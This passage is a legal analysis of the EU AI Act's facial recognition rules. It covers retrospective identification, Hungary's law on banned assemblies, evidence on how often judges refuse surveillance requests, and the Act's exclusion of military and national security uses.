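Police must document each use, including searches that need no authorisation, so a supervisor can check whether they had the facts they relied on, but only by requesting the file. The yearly reports may combine several uses. The Act does not require police to count the exempt searches separately, and it does not require anyone to publish the reports.

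### What "untargeted" means

Article 26(10) prohibits police from using retrospective identification "in an untargeted way, without any link to a criminal offence" or one of the other permitted purposes. A police lawyer could argue that any link to an offence makes a search targeted. On that reading, police could identify everyone who attended a demonstration where somebody broke a window.

Recital 95 supports a stricter reading. Under the recital, searches should be limited to particular individuals, places and periods, and should use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. They should not lead to indiscriminate surveillance, and the retrospective rules should not be used to get around Article 5. A court could rely on the recital to choose between the two readings.

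### Three cases near the boundary

**Footage searched minutes after capture.** Suppose police compare a thief's face with their photographs ten minutes after a theft on a station platform. If the thief is probably still there, the search would probably count as real-time under the Commission's test for a significant delay, and Article 5 would prohibit it because theft is not a listed offence. If the recording shows him running out of the station, the search is retrospective and exempt from authorisation. Police who are unsure which rule applies would therefore have a reason to wait until he has gone. This is an odd result for the victim, but it keeps officers from stopping someone on a match they have had no time to check.

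Suppose a city's cameras record 300,000 faces a day, and software compares them each night with photographs of 2,000 wanted people. The search is retrospective because most passers-by left hours ago. At one false match per ten million comparisons, it would produce 60 false matches a night. Every wanted person has some link to an offence, so the lenient reading of "untargeted" might allow the search. On the stricter reading it is unlawful, because it is not limited to a particular place, period or offence. Police would also need authorisation to search for the wanted people, because they have already identified them. Repeated every night, the search would give police much of the same information as a live system, which is the kind of circumvention that Recital 95 describes.

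Searching footage of a protest the day after it was filmed is clearly retrospective. If the footage shows a demonstrator throwing a stone, police may identify that person without authorisation. They may also want to identify the thirty people standing nearby. Standing near the stone-thrower is a verifiable fact, but it is hardly "directly linked" to the offence, so the exemption from authorisation should not apply. However, the police themselves decide whether it does.

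### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

A state can weaken these limits by making attendance itself an offence, as Hungary did in 2025. Since 2016 Hungary has had a central face recognition system that uses photographs from identity cards, passports, driving licences and other records, so most Hungarians are in a searchable state database, according to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026). Police could originally use facial recognition only for petty offences that carried a custodial sentence. In March 2025 Parliament, under Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, extended this to all petty offences, including jaywalking, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*.

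Act III of 2025 also changed the assembly law to prohibit events that breach Hungary's child protection rules (CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*). Those rules restricted the depiction of homosexuality and gender change, so police could ban Pride marches. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*.

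HCLU and three partner organisations argue that the system is real-time, although it works with still images, because police have a direct connection to it and could compare new pictures during a march. They also argue that a short delay still counts as real-time if identification is fast enough to affect people's behaviour at the event. The second argument is weaker because fear of a search weeks later can also keep people at home, so a test based on behaviour would class almost no searches as retrospective.

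Under the Commission's test, identifying marchers while they are still marching is real-time. Article 5 prohibits it, since attending a banned march is not a listed offence. A system does not breach Article 5 merely by being capable of such identification. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers spotted facial recognition vans at the Budapest and Pécs Pride marches in 2025, but these sightings do not show how police used the vans. Authorities began criminal proceedings against the organisers. Police took no action against participants at the 2025 Budapest march, but HCLU's Máté Szabó told an audience that the cameras had already made it clear that participants could be identified later.

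If police had searched the film a week later, the retrospective rules would have given the marchers little protection, even if those rules had already applied. A recording of someone at a banned march is an objective and verifiable fact directly linked to the offence of attending it, so police could argue that every marcher was a potential suspect and identify the whole crowd without authorisation. The marchers could reply that a petty offence is not a "criminal offence" under the Act, which would leave the search without a permitted link. That reply is uncertain, because EU law can treat an offence as criminal even if national law does not. The marchers would be safer relying on Recital 95's warning against indiscriminate surveillance.

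The Commission criticised the law when Hungary passed it, and a spokesperson said it would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. More than 40 organisations later asked the Commission to investigate. A year on, ECNL found that the use of facial recognition in Hungary remained unchallenged.

In April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz. That month the CJEU ruled that the 2021 child protection law on which the march bans relied breached EU law. Police accepted the Budapest Pride planned for 27 June, although the provisions that could justify action against marchers were still in force (HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026)). In October Parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the bans on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity from the 2021 law, according to Metro Weekly's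 *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) pointed out in September that the Government's bill left the assembly law's restrictions in place. Earlier that month, Szabó had said that the new Government had not changed the facial recognition law either. As of October 2026, Hungarian police therefore still seem to have the power to use facial recognition for any petty offence.

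### One suspect or a whole crowd

EDRi sees "no salient difference" between live and retrospective identification in human rights terms, and considers retrospective identification worse in some cases. Recordings can show where someone went and whom they met over months or years, including a journalist's meetings with sources. Giannini and Tas add that police have more data than in live identification and more time to process it.

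Searching for one suspect intrudes less than scanning a crowd when police compare the handbag thief's face with photographs on file, because they do not have to identify any other passenger. Defenders of the weaker regime can make this argument, but it does not apply to tracing a known suspect through a month of recordings, because the system must then compare the face of everyone who used the station. Article 26(10) broadly follows this distinction by exempting the thief's initial identification from authorisation and requiring it for the trace.

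The exemption is still very wide. It applies to any criminal offence, however minor. It probably covers a large share of police searches, because investigators often have a picture of an offender but no name, though there seem to be no figures on this. The comparison with a crowd also understates the risk of error. If police compare one face with a national database of eight million photographs, and one comparison in a million produces a false match, they can expect eight false matches. At the same rate, the live search for two people among 40,000 passengers would produce an average of 0.08 false matches. Investigators have more time to check the eight matches, but if the thief is not in the database, all eight are of innocent people.

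The reply therefore justifies a lighter procedure for identifying one person whom a camera recorded committing an offence, but not letting the police alone decide whether the evidence is good enough. Member States may adopt stricter rules, and could require the police to record the facts in writing before each exempt search and to count such searches and their false matches each year. The Commission could recommend the same, since the amending regulation in the European Union's Official Journal now requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26, though without a deadline.

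## Whether judges refuse surveillance requests in practice

Sweden's and Italy's laws on live identification both date from 2026, so hardly any authorisations under Article 5 exist to study. The closest evidence comes from phone taps, search warrants and intelligence operations, where officials also need prior approval. Reviewers in those fields approve almost every request, but that alone does not show whether they review requests properly.

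### How often reviewers refuse

Two German research teams published studies of telephone tapping in 2003. The larger study, *Rechtswirklichkeit und Effizienz der Überwachung der Telekommunikation* (Albrecht, Dorsch and Krüpe 2003), examined 523 case files from 1998, of which 501 contained phone taps. These involved 1,488 orders and 2,370 telephone lines. The team also sent questionnaires to about 6,000 police officers, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers, of whom about 46% replied, and interviewed 43 practitioners. The Federal Ministry of Justice commissioned the work.

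Judges refused 0.4% of requests, excluding urgent taps that prosecutors had already ordered. They granted about 90% as requested, added something in about 4% and changed something, mostly the duration, in about 1%. The remaining files did not allow a comparison.

The other team, led by the Bielefeld law professors Backes and Gusy, studied files from four prosecution offices. Richard Albrecht, who was unconnected with the larger study, reports in his scathing review of the judges' conduct, *Die Erosion des Richtervorbehaltes bei Telefonüberwachung/en* (2004), that the team collected 554 taps from 173 criminal proceedings. Gusy counted one refusal in more than 500 requests.

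Both studies may understate refusals. The larger study drew its files from proceedings that the authorities had recorded as involving a tap, so it could not include cases in which a judge refused the only request. The Bielefeld sample seems to have the same gap. The effect is probably small, because practitioners interviewed for the larger study also described refusals as rare exceptions.

In the Netherlands, a review board called the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB) checks requests from the two intelligence services. The AI Act does not cover national security work, but the board publishes unusually detailed figures. A minister first approves the use of a power such as hacking, and the service may normally begin only once the board has found that approval lawful. In 2025 the TIB assessed 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% the year before. It later approved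 revised versions of nearly 70% of these, so only 1.3% of all requests, about one a week, were permanently refused.

The largest study of this kind, *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), analysed search warrants in the US state of Utah, using records from the state's electronic warrant platform. It covers more than 33,000 applications over three years, according to UConn Today, the news site of de Figueiredo's university.

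| System | Requests | Refused at first | Refused in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, phone taps, 1998 files | 1,488 orders | 0.4% | Not measured |
| Germany, phone taps, four prosecution offices | More than 500 | One request | Not measured |
| Netherlands, intelligence powers, 2025 | 4,615 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Utah, search warrants | More than 33,000 | Under 7% | 2% |

The last two rows show that a refusal rate depends on what one counts. The annual reports under Article 5 count decisions. If a judge refuses a live search, then approves it after the police shorten the watch list, the report would presumably show two decisions and one refusal. A reader could not tell that the search went ahead, or that the refusal had narrowed it.

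In a Dutch case, an intelligence service applied under a temporary law to extend an operation that had run for years. The TIB expected to find the extension unlawful under that law but did not want the operation to stop during a possible appeal, so it suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law. It then refused the first request and immediately approved the second, which meant that the case counted as a refusal in the statistics even though the operation continued.

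### Two countries with the same approval rate

An approval rate alone does not show how well judges screen out unfounded requests. Suppose that in each of two countries, judges decide 1,000 requests in a year and approve 980 of them, or 98%. In the first country, the police check their requests carefully, only 20 are unfounded, and the judges refuse all 20. In the second, the police check very little, 300 requests are unfounded, and the judges refuse only 20 of them.

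| Hypothetical figures | Careful police | Careless police | Required in Article 5 reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Approvals | 980 | 980 | Yes |
| Share of unfounded requests that judges refused | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 300 (7%) | No |
| Unfounded requests that judges approved | 0 | 280 | No |
| Unfounded requests expected among 50 approved files picked at random | 0 | 14 | No |

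The annual reports would look identical. In the second country, however, more than a quarter of the approved searches should never have taken place.

Re-examining approved files would distinguish the two. In the second country, a random sample of ten files would include at least one unfounded request about 97% of the time. Showing that a system works well takes a larger sample. If a sample of 50 contained no unfounded requests, up to about 6% of the approvals, or nearly 60 searches, could still plausibly be unfounded. A state that receives 40 requests a year for live identification could re-examine all of them.

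The people re-examining the requests should not know what the judge decided, so the sample should also include some refused requests. They also need the investigation file, because if the police left out a fact that weakened their case, a second reader of the same application would miss it too.

Whether a search succeeds is a poor guide to whether the request was justified, because a well-founded search may find nothing and an unfounded one may succeed by luck. Albrecht and colleagues found that phone taps helped the investigation in about 60% of proceedings, but succeeded in only about 24% of those where police wanted to locate someone. That does not prove that the unsuccessful requests were unjustified. But if live searches almost never found the person sought, a supervisor would have reason to ask how good the police's grounds were for expecting that person to be there.

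Even basic records of surveillance may be missing. The Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) reports on a review of more than 3,200 German legal provisions that authorise surveillance. It calls for substantial improvements in how the authorities document surveillance measures.

### Which country the evidence resembles

Some prosecutors told the Bielefeld researchers that the nearly complete agreement between judges and prosecutors proved that the judges were superfluous. They argued that their requests were good and the judges had nothing to add. Their argument depends on the requests actually being good. Even if they are, the police might be sending good requests partly because they expect a judge to read them, and unfounded requests could increase without that review.

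The German files give some reason to doubt the prosecutors' premise. In 24 proceedings, about 5% of those with taps, Albrecht and colleagues found signs that investigators had got around the statutory list of offences for which tapping is allowed. The researchers call these isolated cases, but the share is larger than the 0.4% of requests that judges refused, although the first figure is a percentage of proceedings and the second of telephone lines. This is the closest either study comes to re-examining approved requests.

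Judges also rarely refused requests that contained little information. In 40% of cases the prosecutor's request did not specify what the police hoped to learn, beyond a general reference to investigating the facts.

The Dutch figures, by contrast, suggest that the review board, the TIB, does not approve requests automatically, because it refused more of them when their quality fell. The TIB attributes part of the rise in unlawful requests to avoidable mistakes, such as missing information or an incomplete description of how intrusive a method was. These mistakes accounted for over a quarter of the refusals at the civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and about 15% at its military counterpart, the MIVD. The board links them partly to a decision, mainly at the AIVD, to do fewer internal legal checks. More than half of the board's refusals also involved proportionality, which requires a judgement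 about the operation. This is the board's own account, however, and outsiders cannot check how many unlawful requests it missed because the operations are secret.

### Time and ready-made orders

De Figueiredo and colleagues report that the median review in Utah took three minutes, and that judges opened, read and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. They conclude, allowing for the length and complexity of the warrants, that judges approved many without reading them carefully or in full.

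KSL NewsRadio reports that the Utah Judiciary objected to inaccuracies in the article and problems with its methods. Years earlier, The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found that one judge had approved a search after 26 seconds, although the request included a nine-page statement. Court officials told the newspaper that reviews could be very short because a judge who had already refused a request would need little time to check the corrections, or because several requests from one investigation might repeat the same facts.

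The first explanation can account for only part of the pattern. About 93% of applications succeeded at the first attempt and 98% in the end, so only about 5% succeeded after a refusal. Even if judges had approved all of those within a minute, they would make up about half of the one in ten approved that quickly. Repeated facts could explain many of the others.

A legal scholar's Jotwell review considers similar shortcomings likely elsewhere in the United States, though this is an opinion rather than a research finding. Only four empirical studies examined how warrant approval works in practice there in the 45 years up to 2026, according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026).

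Almost all the investigating judges whom Albrecht and colleagues interviewed mentioned their workload. One said he could spend ten to thirty minutes at most on a tapping order, though the German studies did not time judges. Another gave priority to measures he considered more serious, such as arrest warrants. In 70% of cases, the judge decided by the day after the request.

Some German judges saved time by signing orders that prosecutors had drafted. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties association, cites a ruling by a local court in Würzburg which says that prosecutors attached a fully drafted order on the court's letterhead, and that judges usually signed it unchanged because of their workload, though "not unchecked". The association replies that such review gives citizens only the impression of protection, and that the state might as well leave the decision to the prosecutor.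 A prosecutor in Bielefeld compared judges to notaries and said they often asked only where to sign.

The two German studies produced similar figures for the quality of the orders. Backes and Gusy found that 74 of 307 orders, or 24%, fully met the legal requirements. Albrecht and colleagues rated 23.5% as substantively reasoned and 22.5% as formulaic. The rest fell in between or could not be classified. Albrecht and colleagues relied partly on their readers' impressions, and a badly reasoned order may still authorise a justified tap.

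One judge told the Bielefeld researchers that he always checked more than he wrote down. Albrecht and colleagues agree that sparse written reasons do not prove a superficial review, but they consider them some indication of one. Another judge said that no higher court had ever overturned one of his orders. This is weak evidence of careful review, because people can challenge a tap only if they know about it. The files recorded that the authorities had notified someone for only about 15% of the tapped lines, and contained no trace of notification for two thirds. The CJEU accepted Bulgaria's template approvals on condition that the person concerned could later read the application. The German files show that this safeguard can easily fail.

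Requests for live identification should be much rarer than requests for phone taps, at least at first, so a judge might treat each one as an important case. But phone tapping became more common in Germany, where judges and prosecutors issued more than four times as many orders in 2000 as in 1995. If requests for live identification grew in the same way, judges would have less time for each one, and the requests would come to seem routine.

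### What seems to make review substantive

The evidence comes from comparisons between systems and from individual cases. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gave only some judges more time or technical help.

The case for technical staff rests mainly on the TIB. Two of its three members have wide judicial experience, the third is a technical expert, and legal and technical advisers prepare the decisions. The board has about 15 full-time posts and receives nearly 90 requests a week, so it can spend at most six or seven staff hours on each, including administrative work. This is a rough upper limit, but it is far more than a German judge's half hour. The TIB's workload is growing too. TIB (2025) reported that the number of decisions rose by more than 30% in 2024, and the board hired three more advisers in 2025.

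One refusal shows what such expertise can add. The military intelligence service's request to use its hacking power did not describe the specific technical risks. The board knew from its own work that such risks existed, and it refused because neither it nor the minister could make an informed judgement without that description. A judge who had only the request would have had no sign that anything was missing. With live identification, the missing information might be a test showing that the system often misidentifies children.

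In another case, the TIB misunderstood a request despite its expertise. The Council of State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, annulled the TIB's refusal in May 2025 because the TIB had assumed a wider or different scope than the minister intended, and a different method of reducing the data. The TIB can ask the services for more information or a presentation before it decides. A judge considering a face recognition request should have the same option, because a written description of a technical system is easy to misread.

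Reviewers can also learn from the results of surveillance already approved. Dutch approvals usually last three months, and a service that wants to continue must apply again. When deciding whether to extend bulk interception of internet cables, the TIB considers how much useful intelligence the method has produced, and it reports that the yield is still small compared with the amount of data collected. German judges had a similar opportunity when prosecutors asked to extend a tap, but made little use of it. Their extension orders were no better reasoned than the first ones, and 28% were formulaic. Sometimes a different judge handled the extension and had to learn the case from scratch.

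A second Dutch body, the CTIVD, checks during and after an operation whether the services follow the rules. The two bodies want to merge into a single supervisor that approves operations and monitors them, and the Government plans to revise the law by summer 2028. The bodies have an obvious interest in a strong supervisor. But a merged body would learn the results of the operations it approved, and Article 5 does not guarantee judges that information. None of these studies examined reviewers who could test the surveillance technology themselves, so the value of direct access to a face recognition system remains debatable.

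The evidence that having to write reasons makes judges examine requests is mixed. When the police had justified a wiretap well, the share of court orders with substantive reasons rose from 23.5% to about 34%. When the prosecutor had done so, it rose to about 36%, but the share of orders that simply reproduced the request also rose, from about 21% to nearly 44%. Good reasons in an order may therefore reflect the skill of whoever wrote the request, and having to write reasons makes a judge read the file only if nobody else supplies a draft.

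A duty to give reasons only for refusals can also discourage them. Since July 2024, Dutch ministers have been able to appeal against some of the TIB's decisions. The board must now address every legal element in those decisions, including the uncontroversial ones, and appeals take up much of its small staff's time. A minister has no reason to appeal against an approval, so refusing takes the board more work than approving. For live identification, a state could avoid this by requiring reasons of similar length for approvals and refusals.

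The German researchers also describe a Danish rule that a court must appoint a lawyer to represent the absent suspect's interests against the investigators before it decides on a phone tap. The lawyer is an outsider because the suspect's own lawyer might reveal the tap.

Both Bielefeld professors concluded that judges did not feel called upon to consider the interests of people who did not know about the tap, a weakness the rule addresses. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung der Telekommunikationsüberwachung*, his statement to the German parliament on a later reform bill, Gusy explained that people under secret surveillance cannot defend themselves and normally have no access to the courts. Germany's Constitutional Court has therefore required equivalent controls, which need not always be judicial.

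Albrecht and colleagues did not measure whether the Danish lawyers make refusals more likely. Comparing several countries, they observe that refusals have no practical importance. If this is true of Denmark, the lawyers may achieve little, or investigators may prepare better requests because they expect opposition. The approval rate could not distinguish between these explanations.

In a request for live identification, the lawyer could also speak for the thousands of passers-by, whose interests differ from those of the person sought. If the police applied to search a station for an abducted girl, the lawyer would probably not oppose the search, but could ask why it should run until midnight, how old her photograph is, and how often the system mistakes one child for another. The state would need lawyers available at short notice, as it already needs judges.

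## The exclusion of military, defence and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. The July 2026 amendments left its wording unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The TIB's power over requests from the intelligence services comes from Dutch law, not from the Act.

### The three parts of Article 2(3)

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law. It also does not affect the Member States' competences concerning national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with tasks in that area.

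The next part excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or authorities supply or use them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This applies regardless of who supplies or uses the system, so a private contractor that analyses drone footage for an army is outside the Act, just like the army. Because of the words "in so far", a product that is outside the Act when a soldier uses it can be covered when a police officer does.

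Article 2(1) normally applies the Act to providers and deployers in other countries if people use their system's output in the Union. The last part of Article 2(3) makes an exception for systems that nobody has supplied in the Union, if people use the output there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, if an American system finds tanks in satellite images and a member state's army uses the results only for military purposes, the American operator has no duties under the Act.

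Articles 5 and 14 therefore do not govern a system that recommends military targets, even if it uses face recognition. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence division, has used face recognition from the company Corsight to help identify potential targets. The Act would impose no duties on an EU member state's army for doing the same.

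Suppose such a system recommends 200 people as targets, 20 of whom are civilians. An officer who rejected 16 of those 20 recommendations would still approve attacks on four civilians. The Act would not require the manufacturer to disclose the error rate to the army, or the army to train the officer. Police who used similar software to look for a shoplifter in recorded footage would have to train their operators once the high-risk rules apply.

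### Systems with more than one purpose

*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the rules for mixed uses. The European Commission summarises them by saying that whether the exclusion applies depends on the purpose of the use, not the body carrying it out.

| Use | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army guards its base with a product sold for civilian use | No |
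| An army lends its own system to the police | Yes, to the police use |
| A company sells one system to police and to an intelligence service | Yes, to the company and the police, but not to the service's national security use |
| A police force with military status looks for a murder suspect | Yes |
| An intelligence service scans a station to gather intelligence | No |
| An intelligence service scans a station on behalf of the police | Very probably |

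If the army lends the police a drone with face recognition for one afternoon to look for an abducted girl, Article 5 applies immediately, just as it would to the police's own cameras.

The high-risk rules would be harder to meet. Recital 24 makes the body that uses the system for a new purpose responsible for compliance, and the Commission adds that this body must verify compliance beforehand. But a police force that borrows an army drone cannot redesign its screen. Under Article 25, which the Commission's guidelines quote, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. From December 2027, the police force might therefore be responsible for the drone's design.

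Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi told Besliu that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards. Those standards may show that a drone works in the field, but not necessarily how often it mistakes one child for another in a railway station. The supervisor would also have to learn of the loan, and Besliu found that no single EU institution has the authority to track AI systems paid for by the European Defence Fund after a project ends.

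The provider of a face recognition system offered to both police and intelligence services must make it comply with the Act. The provider can sell the compliant version to both, and needs a second version only if an intelligence service wants something the Act rules out. Vogiatzoglou (2024) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, that companies serving both markets will have to develop two systems, one compliant and one not. She also doubts that a separate product would be profitable. Intelligence officers may therefore use an interface designed to meet the human oversight requirements of Article 14, although the Act does not require anyone to train them.

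Italy's Carabinieri belong to the armed forces but also investigate ordinary crime. Article 3 defines law enforcement by its tasks, including preventing threats to public security, so the Act applies when the Carabinieri look for a murderer. Soldiers who patrol a station on behalf of the police are also engaged in law enforcement.

The exclusion is less clear for missions abroad. ECNL (2022) objected that an earlier draft left open whether military activities included peacekeeping, post-conflict stabilisation and helping other countries fight terrorism. The final Act does not define "military" or "defence" either.

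The Act requires police to obtain an authorisation before scanning a station for terrorists, but it does not require one when an intelligence service runs the same cameras against the same suspects. It also does not require the service to limit the search to specifically targeted individuals. If the service compared 40,000 passengers in an evening with a list of 2,000 names, at one false match per million comparisons, it could expect 80 false matches, compared with 0.08 in the search for the girl and her abductor.

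Suppose the service sends one of these matches to the police, who arrest the man. For systems in the Union, the exclusion depends on how people use the system, not how they use its output, so the service could argue that it used the system exclusively for national security and merely reported a danger afterwards. But for systems outside the Union, the exclusion in Article 2(3) ends if anyone in the Union uses the output for another purpose. It would be odd if the Act could apply when the police received a match from abroad, but not when they received one from their own country's service.

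A court would probably look at the arrangement between the service and the police. If the service passed on a single warning about a planned attack, the scan would probably stay outside the Act. If the police supplied the names or received every match, the service would be working on their behalf, like a shopping mall that looks for shoplifters at the police's request, and Article 5 would apply. Even after a single warning, EU data protection law for the police, including its limits on automated decisions, governs what officers do with the name.

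### The reasons for the exclusion and the objections

Recital 24 bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security is the sole responsibility of each Member State. For military uses, it adds that defence policy is subject to public international law and describes that law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, it also cites operational needs and the national rules that already apply.

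Those national rules can be substantial. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, point to the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, which requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithmic models. They suggest that these duties may match the human oversight and accuracy requirements in Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act. But they doubt that the argument holds for states whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices.

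Another objection is that governments can decide for themselves which uses to label as national security. Article 2(3) does not require a state to tell a supervisor that it is relying on the exclusion, or to give reasons. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) gives the example of BOSCO, a Spanish program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. In 2018 the civil society organisation Civio asked for its source code, and the Government refused, citing national security. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the Government to disclose the code. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for refusing an equality body access to a welfare algorithm.

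Both disputes concerned access to information, not Article 2(3), and Prabu and Wisniak do not identify a government that has used Article 2(3) to avoid the Act. Hungary, for example, had not invoked national security to justify its face recognition law. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, since governments often classify such programs. In BOSCO, the government claimed national security even over an electricity voucher, and the courts took seven years to give a final answer.

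The exclusion also covers some of the uses of AI with the gravest consequences. Military software that recommends whom to kill is exempt from the human oversight that Article 14 requires of software that marks exams. Constantino and van der Linden argue that this undermines the Act's human-centred approach. The legislators reasoned that other law protects people in war, but this is convincing only if that law contains comparable checks.

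### What counts as national security

In October 2020, the CJEU held in *Privacy International* (C-623/17) that a measure does not fall outside EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. The case concerned British rules that made telecoms companies hand over communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies.

According to Vogiatzoglou, the CJEU in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18) confined the national security exception to purely governmental activities. EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers.

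Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts this case law, because it also excludes private companies that work for the state. That seems too strong, because the CJEU was interpreting the scope of existing privacy legislation, and the EU's legislators may give a new law a narrower scope. Constantino and van der Linden make the safer argument that the Treaty did not require the legislators to exclude these systems.

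In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU defined "national security" as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. The general risk of unrest or serious crime is a matter of public security. An intelligence service that scanned a station for an armed robber therefore could not rely on the exclusion.

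Prabu and Wisniak ask whether rulings on telecoms data extend to AI. The CJEU's definition of national security very probably does, since the court has also applied it in cases about Latvian drivers' penalty points and the Polish courts, and the Commission uses it in its guidelines on the Act. In *SpaceNet*, a German case, the CJEU added that sufficiently concrete circumstances must show the threat to be genuine and either present or foreseeable. This condition may not apply to AI, because it limited one particular measure, the storage of everyone's communications data.

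Terrorism remains difficult to classify because it threatens both national and public security. Vogiatzoglou notes that the CJEU separates the two partly by how concrete and immediate the threat is, and a manufacturer cannot know this when it sells a product.

### The law that still applies to intelligence services

Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law continues to apply if a company or the police originally collected the data. An intelligence service that took over a railway company's live camera feed would then have to comply with that law and the EU Charter. If the service installed its own cameras, it would be subject mainly to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

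*La Quadrature du Net* also contains a rule close to Article 14. The CJEU allowed states facing a serious terrorist threat to have everyone's communications data analysed automatically, subject to effective review by a court or an independent body. Because such analysis produces errors, a person must individually re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against someone. The same reasoning fits face recognition on a railway company's cameras, though the CJEU has not extended it to such cameras.

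The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security. The *Zakharov* judgment concerned a security service, so its requirement that an authorising body be able to verify the facts behind a request applies directly to intelligence work. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the Commission cites, the European Court of Human Rights called face recognition highly intrusive and found its use against a protester disproportionate. A service that scanned faces in a station without an informed and independent check would risk breaching the Convention, but few of the people it scanned would find out.

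The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI adds little here. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. Constantino and van der Linden note that a 2023 draft exempted only "essential" national security interests, a limit that the final text dropped.

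States can also close part of the gap themselves. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, recommends stricter national safeguards and transparent oversight.

### The law that still applies to military AI

Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, found no binding legislation on the use of AI in conflict, either in the EU or internationally. General international law still applies. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security research institute, lists the prohibition on the use of force, human rights law and humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

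Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds every EU Member State, contains the most relevant duties. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish it. A government could also argue that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon or a method of warfare.

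Even a careful review may miss how an AI system will behave later. Chair AI Regulation's *The Challenges of AI-Enabled LAWS for Adaptive Legal Reviews* presents Theodoros Karathanasis's argument that current testing methods cannot deal adequately with the risks of AI-enabled autonomous weapons. An Article 36 review resembles product approval more than a judge's decision on a particular search, since it does not require anyone to look at an individual target.

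Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must not launch the attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This is the closest the law of war comes to requiring an informed approver. An officer who approved 200 targets recommended by software without asking how often it was wrong would have trouble showing that they had done everything feasible to verify them.

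However, feasibility depends on the circumstances, and an officer under fire can reasonably check less than one who planned the attack a week earlier. The Protocol also does not require the approver to be independent, so the commander who wants the attack may verify the target. Article 82 requires armed forces to have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but the advisers do not have to approve attacks.

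Supporters of military AI expect it to improve compliance with these rules. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report the claim that it makes operations more accurate. Constantino and van der Linden accept that AI could improve decisions, and that refusing to use it could then be irresponsible, but they question whether it can distinguish fighters from civilians or judge proportionality.

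They also regard enforcement as the main weakness of the law of war, because tribunals act years later, if at all, and AI makes it harder to establish who was responsible. Kowalczewska sees human oversight as common ground between the AI Act and the international debate on autonomous weapons. Article 14 at least lists what an overseer must be able to understand and do, whereas a court judging an attack would have to infer from the word "feasible" what the officer should have known about the software.
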